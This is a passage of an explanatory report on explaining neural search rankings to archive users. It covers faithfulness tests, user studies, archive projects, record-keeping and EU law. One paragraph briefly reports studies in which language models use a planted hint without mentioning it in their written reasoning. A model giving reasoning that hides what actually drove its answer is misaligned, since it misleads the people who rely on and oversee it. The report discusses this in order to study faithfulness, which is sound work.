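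This is a single example, and EXS deletes words at random, so two explanations of the same unedited passage might also have differed. The ranker could also have reacted strongly to a small edit, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a method that always credited the longest word in a letter would be very stable and almost always wrong.

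Testing explanations on a ranker with a known rule avoids some of this guesswork. *RankingSHAP* does this with its hand-written, biased ranker of job candidates, and sets out what an explanation should show in each of five searches. The RankingSHAP method gave the expected explanation in all five. Ordinary SHAP values did so in two, as did a simpler method that picks the two features with the largest effect. In a search with no special cases, the simpler method picked neither the job requirements nor the university, although the requirements mattered most.

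This is good evidence that RankingSHAP can find a bias in a ranker with five named features. A cross-encoder that ranks letters is much harder to explain, and a method that finds an obvious rule may still miss the less obvious patterns a network learns from examples. The same researchers chose the rules, the expectations and the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Planted cues can also test written reasoning. Researchers slip a hint into a question, check that it changes a language model's answer, and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several such studies, which found that models, including recent ones trained to reason, often leave the hint out. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that smaller models often give more faithful explanations than larger ones. None of this work was about search,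 but an archive could run a similar check on a reasoning reranker by adding a phrase like "highly relevant" to a few letters. If those letters rose in the ranking and the written reasons never mentioned the phrase, staff would know that the reasons were incomplete.

### What happened when people saw explanations

People seem to want some idea of why a result appears. Mi and Jiang (2019), in *Understanding the Interpretability of Search Result Summaries*, collected 40 people's judgements of 1,252 results. Participants were less likely to click on a result if they couldn't tell why the search engine had retrieved it. Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues, in *Investigating searchers’ mental models to inform search explanations*, surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11, and found that most had a fairly simple picture of how web search works.

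In *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, Ramos and Eickhoff (2020) tested the simplest kind of explanation, a bar beside each result showing how much each query word added to its BM25 score. They recruited 150 people online and asked them to research the structural problems of high-speed aircraft, then take a quiz. Fifty saw only titles, 50 saw titles and abstracts, and 50 saw titles, abstracts and the bars.

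| Results page | Time per session | Average survey answer (1 to 5) | Frustration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 85.9 seconds | 3.25 | 9.30 |
| Titles and abstracts | 70.7 seconds | 3.09 | 10.42 |
| Titles, abstracts and bars | 67.6 seconds | 3.79 | 7.42 |

People who saw the bars found the page clearer and less frustrating, but they did no better in the quiz. Ramos and Eickhoff excluded anyone who failed it four times, which would have made a difference harder to detect. The gain in speed was also small, and most of it came from the abstracts, with the bars saving only another three seconds. The searches took about a minute, whereas a historian's may go on for weeks.

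The early matching network DRMM gave similar results. *Investigating the Explainability Potentials of the Deep Relevance Matching Model* (Chios, 2020) added two explanations to DRMM's results pages. A doughnut chart showed how much weight the network gave each query word, and a thumbnail of each document highlighted the passage that best matched the query. Twenty-two volunteers each saw three pages with these explanations and three without. Using only the page, they had to decide which of its five documents were relevant.

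The volunteers' agreement that they could understand why the results were there rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision rose from 53% to 59% and recall from 62% to 75%, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The volunteers without explanations also had some help, since both pages showed the best passage as the extract.

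The doughnut chart can't show why one document ranks above another. DRMM's word weights depend only on the query, so the chart is the same for all five documents. The volunteers may have felt they understood the ranking better without learning anything about why the documents were in that order.

*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries*, described earlier, did find that people judged relevance faster and more accurately with its explanations, but those explanations described what the documents were about. They may be more useful to someone deciding what to open. A historian who sees a bar for "strike" knows the word is in the letter but not which kind of strike it means. A sentence about dockers stopping work would make that clear.

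### Measuring whether a search system is explainable

In *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, Chen and Eickhoff (2022) tried to replace one-off survey questions with a standard questionnaire. They took 26 aspects of explainability from earlier research and wrote two statements for each, one positive and one negative. People recruited online tried one of three mock search pages and rated how much they agreed with each of the 52 statements. After removing careless responses, Chen and Eickhoff had 459 sets of answers.

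Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly, left nineteen statements in two groups. One group is about usefulness, with statements such as "I would use this search engine in my everyday life". The other is about obstacles, such as not understanding why a result is ranked where it is. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and weights each answer by how closely the statement is tied to its group.

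Chen and Eickhoff then tested the questionnaire on 100 other people, who used a working BM25 search engine with or without bars for the query words. The version with bars scored 0.67 and the version without them 0.44. People who saw the bars spent less time on each query but made more queries, and took slightly longer overall (12.0 minutes against 11.4).

The questionnaire measures how explainable a system seems, not how faithful its explanations are. One of the mock pages used to develop it showed bars with hypothetical scores. Chen and Eickhoff's list of aspects included accuracy, meaning how well the page describes the engine's ranking, but the analysis kept no statement about it. The analysis did keep a statement about understanding the engine's true decision process, but people who see only the results page cannot check that. A supplier could get a high score with attractive bars unrelated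 to how its ranker works.

None of these studies tested archivists, librarians or historians. Historians did try ClioQuery, but it lists documents by date, so there was no ranking to explain. Chios suggested professional searchers as the next group to study, because they are more critical of results and want more control. I would guess that they would get less from bars and more from information about coverage and cut-offs.

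### Trust in a wrong ranking

An explanation can make people trust a ranking more without improving it. In Ramos and Eickhoff's experiment, people who saw explanatory bars agreed more strongly than people who saw only titles and abstracts that the order of the results reflected their trustworthiness. BM25, which ranked the results for both groups, does not take trustworthiness into account. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the group with bars and the group with only titles was not significant, but such an effect should worry an archive.

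These bars were perfectly faithful. Letter D, about lightning striking the harbour wall, would have full bars for both "harbour" and "strike". A historian in a hurry could easily take them to confirm that the letter is about the dispute. An unfaithful explanation could be worse. If a language model wrote "describes unrest at the docks" beside the same letter, even a careful reader would have no reason to doubt it before opening the letter.

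Research outside search doesn't settle how large the risk is. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations reliably made people feel they understood a model better. About half of the relevant studies found that explanations also increased trust, and the other half couldn't confirm it. The paper based on Chios's thesis, *Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements* (2021), gives gaining users' trust as a reason to explain search results. But the version of DRMM in the thesis had an nDCG of 0.318 on news articles, well below BM25's 0.424, so it isn't clear that users should have trusted it more.

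Explanations that describe an answer's weaknesses can help people trust the better of two answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of AI-written answers to the same question, one good and one deliberately poor. People said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. The poor answers came with blunt explanations, such as that the answer could not be traced to any source. People trusted the good answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

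That is a large effect, but in 135 comparisons people still didn't favour the good answer. Some preferred the poor one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and several thought sources didn't matter for questions of opinion. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons, so the sample is smaller than the number of comparisons suggests. Everyone saw the answers without explanations first, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped they would choose the second time.

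All the explanations in that study were truthful, so it can't show what misleading ones would do. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a suitable design, using classifiers that detect offensive tweets. Each of three classifiers (accurate, mediocre and very poor) is paired with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none, giving nine groups. The same design would work for search. If historians trusted a bad ranking more with unfaithful explanations than with none, the explanations would be harmful.

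### Why few search pages explain their results

The first workshop on explainability in information retrieval took place in Padua in July 2025 at SIGIR, a major conference on search. In their *Report on the Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval (WExIR)*, Heuss, Chen and colleagues (2025) record that working search systems rarely use the explanation methods researchers have developed. Participants also said that users don't seem to use explanations much when systems provide them.

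The participants suggested several reasons: ready-made tools were lacking, explanations might be a novelty that wears off, and many explanations don't help people decide what to do next. The last reason seems the most important for archives. A historian who learns that adding "walkout" to the query would bring up five more letters can go and find them, but knowing that "dockers" contributed 0.335 to letter C's score doesn't help them find the next letter.

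The participants also noted that some systems have become less transparent by replacing ranked lists with AI-written summaries. A list at least shows which results came second and third. These are the impressions of specialists at a workshop, and the report gives no figures on how many systems offer explanations or how often people open them.

Explanations can be valuable even if people rarely use them. Heuss and colleagues report that the discussion still favoured offering them for high-stakes searches and for the rare cases when results differ from what the user expected. A historian might ignore the explanation button for months, then need it badly when a search doesn't return a letter they know about.

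Workshop participants also called for a shared vocabulary, common test data and more attempts to repeat earlier experiments. They wanted researchers to say plainly whether they are testing how well an explanation fits the model or how useful it is to a user. The second workshop, on 24 July 2026, covered explainability beyond the classical search pipeline. WExIR (2026), its announcement, acknowledged that progress had been slower than in related fields and set out plans for a research roadmap and a proposal for a special journal issue.

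## What can an archive or search service do, and what must it disclose?

Archives can do a lot to make neural search easier to check, although few people open explanations when a search page offers them. Most archives are at an early stage in using AI. In a 2023 survey of 241 small archives, 29% already used it, mainly to transcribe records and describe images and texts. Bettina Joergens of the State Archives of North Rhine-Westphalia cites the survey in *Open Data and AI. New chances for Archives?* (Herrebout, 2026), the proceedings of an archives symposium.

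### What archives are building

ArchXAI is a joint project of the national archives of Estonia, Finland and Latvia with several research organisations. It publishes its tests as it goes. To prepare for search by meaning, it compared seven embedding models on texts in Estonian, Finnish, Latvian and Russian.

| Test set | Task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSimLex | Judge how similar two words are | 1,888 word pairs per available language |
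| TAPACO | Find a paraphrase in the same language | 239 Estonian, 3,000 Finnish and 3,000 Russian texts |
| FLORES | Find a sentence's translation | 900 sentence pairs per pair of languages |
| MR-TyDi | Find the text that answers a query | 6,560 Finnish and 5,366 Russian queries |

Only the last task closely resembles a historian's search, and it doesn't cover Estonian or Latvian. The only Latvian results come from matching sentences with their translations.

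The scores don't show how limited this evidence is. ArchXAI rescales the results of each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. If three models found the right translation for 70%, 72% and 75% of sentences, they would score 0, 40 and 100. With a single test, the best model gets 100 even if it is barely better than the others or if all of them are poor. The best model for Latvian scored 100, while the best ones for the other languages scored between 73 and 88. ArchXAI warns that the Latvian ranking mostly reflects search across languages, and describes plans to add more tests.

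ArchXAI's *Choosing AI Models for Archival Work* concludes that search by meaning is useful but should supplement keywords, names, dates, numbers and metadata. Its comparison can't support this advice, because it included only embedding models and no keyword search. But the advice is consistent with the weakness dual encoders have shown with exact names, which matter a great deal to these archives. According to ArchXAI's *AI Assisted Information Request Toolset*, the three national archives received 68,313 information requests in 2025. Many came from people researching their families, who often gave a name shared by hundreds of others and left out the date of birth, which no ranking model can supply.

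The archivists ArchXAI consulted worried that AI would misread historical texts, confuse Russian and German variants of names, or fail to replace what experienced colleagues know. They didn't list being unable to explain a result among their fears. Perhaps they expect to check results themselves, which readers at home often can't do.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is piloting search by meaning for its online catalogue and for presidential email. It also plans a semantic search and a chat interface for the public. Its inventory of AI projects names the technique behind each one and often the supplier. The inventory gives no test results for these searches and doesn't mention what NARA will tell searchers about how the system chose their results. It describes the planned search for the Archives.gov website as replacing literal matching, which ArchXAI advises archives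 to keep.

NARA staff already use an AI search to find all government records about Amelia Earhart's last flight, so that NARA can release them under a presidential directive. A ranked list can put the most likely records first, but it can't show that no others are left, so exact rules still matter. NARA is also testing AI-written catalogue descriptions, so staff should check whether its new search ranks machine-written text higher, as some dual encoders do.

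*Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Lausanne that answers questions by searching 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. A dual encoder selects 50 segments, a cross-encoder picks the best ten, and a language model writes an answer from them. On 384 test questions, the ranking had an nDCG of 0.87, compared with 0.66 for keyword search.

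The interface shows the supporting documents beside each answer and lets users inspect the originals. This helps a historian check the answer, but it doesn't show why these segments ranked above others. The ranking may partly reflect a compromise for speed. Konstantinidis and colleagues chose a slightly less accurate reranker that takes about one second per search because the most accurate one took over 2.5 seconds.

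The system also searches text that a language model has corrected. The best correction cut the share of wrong characters left by one scanning program from 2.90% to 1.53%. A smaller language model raised another program's error rate from 3.66% to 4.80%, because such models tend to add text of their own. A search could therefore match a word that the newspaper never printed. An archive that uses a language model to correct its texts should keep the uncorrected version searchable and link every result to the page image.

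### Practical measures

Some of the most useful measures help an archive or search service answer questions that historians ask, such as what material a search covered and whether a name appears anywhere in that material. These measures don't involve explaining the neural network.

An archive can offer an exact search alongside the neural one so that users can check whether a word occurs, which matters most for names such as Thomas Keogh's. Users should be able to turn off stemming and automatic query expansion, and to sort the matches by date so that no ranking model affects the order.

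**Labels** on each result can show how it got into the list. Letter A would be labelled "found by words and meaning", and letter C "found by meaning, contains neither search word". The letter about lightning might be labelled "found by words only", which hints that it uses "strike" in another sense. A system that merges two lists already has this information, so the labels take little work to add. They are also faithful, because they report what the software did. But they explain only how a letter became a candidate. If a reranker then changes the order, the labels won't show why.

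A saved record of the model version and settings helps staff explain why a list of results differs from last year's. The record should also include the order of the results, because a supplier may withdraw the old model. With a dual encoder, an archive can also keep the vectors for its documents and for each query, which lets staff recalculate the old scores without the old model. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 10,000 letters take up about 31 megabytes, and the vector for one query takes up 3 kilobytes. Staff can't recalculate a cross-encoder's scores without the model itself. Search histories can reveal unpublished research or private family matters, so it would be better to let users save their own records than to keep one for everybody.

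Staff can test a new model by repeating searches with known answers, but a better total can hide losses. Suppose they choose 50 records that particular searches ought to find. The old model puts 41 of them in the top ten results, and the new one puts 43 there. The new model may have gained seven records and lost five, and all five could be handwritten letters from dockers. Staff should look at each loss before they accept the new model.

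The requests an archive has already answered are a good source of such tests, because each pairs a question with the records an archivist found. These tests would favour records that the existing tools can find, so staff should add some that they discovered by other means. They should also include questions that the collection can't answer, especially if an assistant writes the answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues included five such questions in their test to see whether the system would invent something.

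### A record of how the search worked

Archivists call this kind of documentation paradata, which *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) defines as information that archives record and preserve about how AI tools processed their records. The term goes back to the sociologist Mick Couper, who realised in the 1990s that keystrokes and mouse movements could show how people had filled in a computer survey. Specialists in digital heritage later used it for notes on the decisions behind a reconstruction, such as which parts of a virtual building are guesswork.

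RIMPA's *Responsible Use of AI in Archives* (2025) recommends that archives record, throughout a tool's life, why and how they used it, who used it and with what results. Archives already document where their records came from, and this information, called paradata, would do the same for a list of search results.

| Entry | Record for "harbour strike", 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Material searched | Transcriptions of 10,000 letters, no unscanned boxes |
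| Keyword search | BM25, k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75; 520 letters contain at least one search word |
| Search by meaning | Dual encoder, version 2.1; reads the first 512 tokens of each letter |
| Merging | Reciprocal rank fusion of the top 100 from each list, constant 60; keeps 100 letters |
| Reranking | Cross-encoder, version 1.4; reads at most 512 tokens, including the query |
| Path of letter C | Keywords: none; meaning: 12th; merged: 58th; final: 2nd |
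| Reason for this version | 43 of 50 test records in the top ten, against 41 before |
| Decision | Digital archivist, 3 June 2026 |

Most of these entries stay the same until the next upgrade, so the archive can write them once. The software can fill in the rest for each search.

The historian can now state what the search covered and how far down the list they read. The record also shows that finding letter C depended on the dual encoder and a generous cut-off. If the system had sent only 50 candidates to the cross-encoder, as the one in Lausanne does, the letter would not have been among them. The record doesn't show why the cross-encoder moved the letter from 58th place to second. To investigate, staff would have to delete words from the letter or use one of the other explanation methods.

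Some specialists think the new term is unnecessary. Cameron and colleagues cite Mark Mudge, a digital heritage specialist, who calls the boundary between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference". He still wants the documentation but would call it provenance, a word archivists already use. A greater difficulty is getting anyone to write it. In 2012, years after heritage specialists had adopted the idea, such documentation was still the exception in their field. When staff are busy, records that the software produces automatically are more likely to be completed than forms that staff have to fill in.

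### What EU law requires

EU law requires some services to publish their general ranking criteria. These rules rarely apply to an archive's search page for its own records, and none gives a historian the right to an explanation of an individual search result.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that depend on online marketplaces and search engines to reach customers. Under Article 5, a search engine must publish the main parameters that determine its rankings and their relative importance, but it doesn't have to reveal its algorithms. The Regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites, or all those in a particular language. Google fits this definition, but an archive's catalogue search doesn't. A catalogue also isn't a marketplace where businesses offer goods or services to consumers.

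An archive could follow the rule voluntarily with a sentence such as "Results depend mainly on similarity of meaning and then on matching words." This would make its search a little more transparent, but it wouldn't explain why letter C ranks second, because the sentence applies equally to every letter in the list.

Even this general rule may disappear. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to many digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal of the Platform-to-Business Regulation among them. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission considers much of the Regulation redundant because of the Digital Services Act. But *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the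 largest technology companies, relies on the Platform-to-Business Regulation to define a search engine.

National governments have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, deletes many articles of the Regulation but keeps the one on ranking. A further Council document records that, after a meeting later that month, the presidency kept this compromise and added a review every three years. The governments then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position. The final law could still drop the ranking rule, but the 2019 rule applies until a new law takes effect.

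The Digital Services Act of 2022 has a similar rule for online platforms, which store material for their users and publish it at the users' request. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend or prioritise content, including in response to a search. An archive that publishes its own holdings is not normally a platform. A commercial family history site that hosts its members' family trees probably is, unless the company is small. Article 27 applies to platforms and the 2019 rule applies to search engines, so the two don't fully overlap, which weakens the Commission's case for repeal.

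The AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single result. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relied on an AI system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and tools that help judges research facts and the law. A search engine built for a court could count as high-risk, but an archive's public search page would not.

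An amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Rijo explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including user/subject right entered into force* also records a grace period for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

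Article 50 of the AI Act applies to assistants that write answers. The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated text so that software can recognise it. The amendment set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market to meet the marking requirement. Neither duty requires the assistant to show which ten documents it used or how it chose them.

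Archives that buy a search system will therefore have to ask for most of this information in the contract. They could ask for notice before a model changes, a period when the old and new versions run side by side, and a statement of how much of each document the models process. They should also ask for every document's rank at each stage, which the supplier's software already calculates. Without these ranks, nobody can fill in the path of letter C.
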